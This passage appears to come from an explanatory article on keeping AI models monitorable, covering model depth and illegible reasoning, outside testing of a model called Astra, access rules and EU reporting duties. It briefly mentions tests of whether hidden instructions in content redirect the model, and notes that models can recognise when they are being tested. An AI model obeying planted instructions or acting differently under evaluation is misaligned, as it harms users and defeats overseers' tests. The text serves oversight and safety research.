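Even this premise would not guarantee readable reasoning. The measure excludes ordinary post-training by design, so a model's score stays the same even if reinforcement learning makes its writing illegible. Sheffield and colleagues quote Pachocki as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra became harder to monitor without a very large increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

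### Outside tests and access rules

A test that sends requests to a model and scores its replies does not depend on the model's design. For example, OpenAI worked with the security company Gray Swan to test whether instructions hidden in other people's content could redirect Astra. Gray Swan could run the same kind of test on a hybrid or diffusion model.

The method will stay useful for longer than the results. A good score for Astra is weak evidence about its successor, and OpenAI has already dropped two older sets of tests because they had become too easy for recent models. The company also warns that finding no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable, partly because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

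Rules about access can also outlast a model. OpenAI gives parents tools to manage how their children use ChatGPT, and these can stay in place when the company replaces the underlying model. But OpenAI also built rules for teenagers into Astra's post-training, and it has to include those in the next model's training too.

Governments can write reporting rules that apply to any architecture. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to test how well people can monitor their models' reasoning and to publish the results. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the European Union's code of practice, developers file this information with the EU's AI Office. The duty to report could remain even if models stopped reasoning in text, but monitors would then have less to examine. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of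 thought did better than those that saw only a model's actions.
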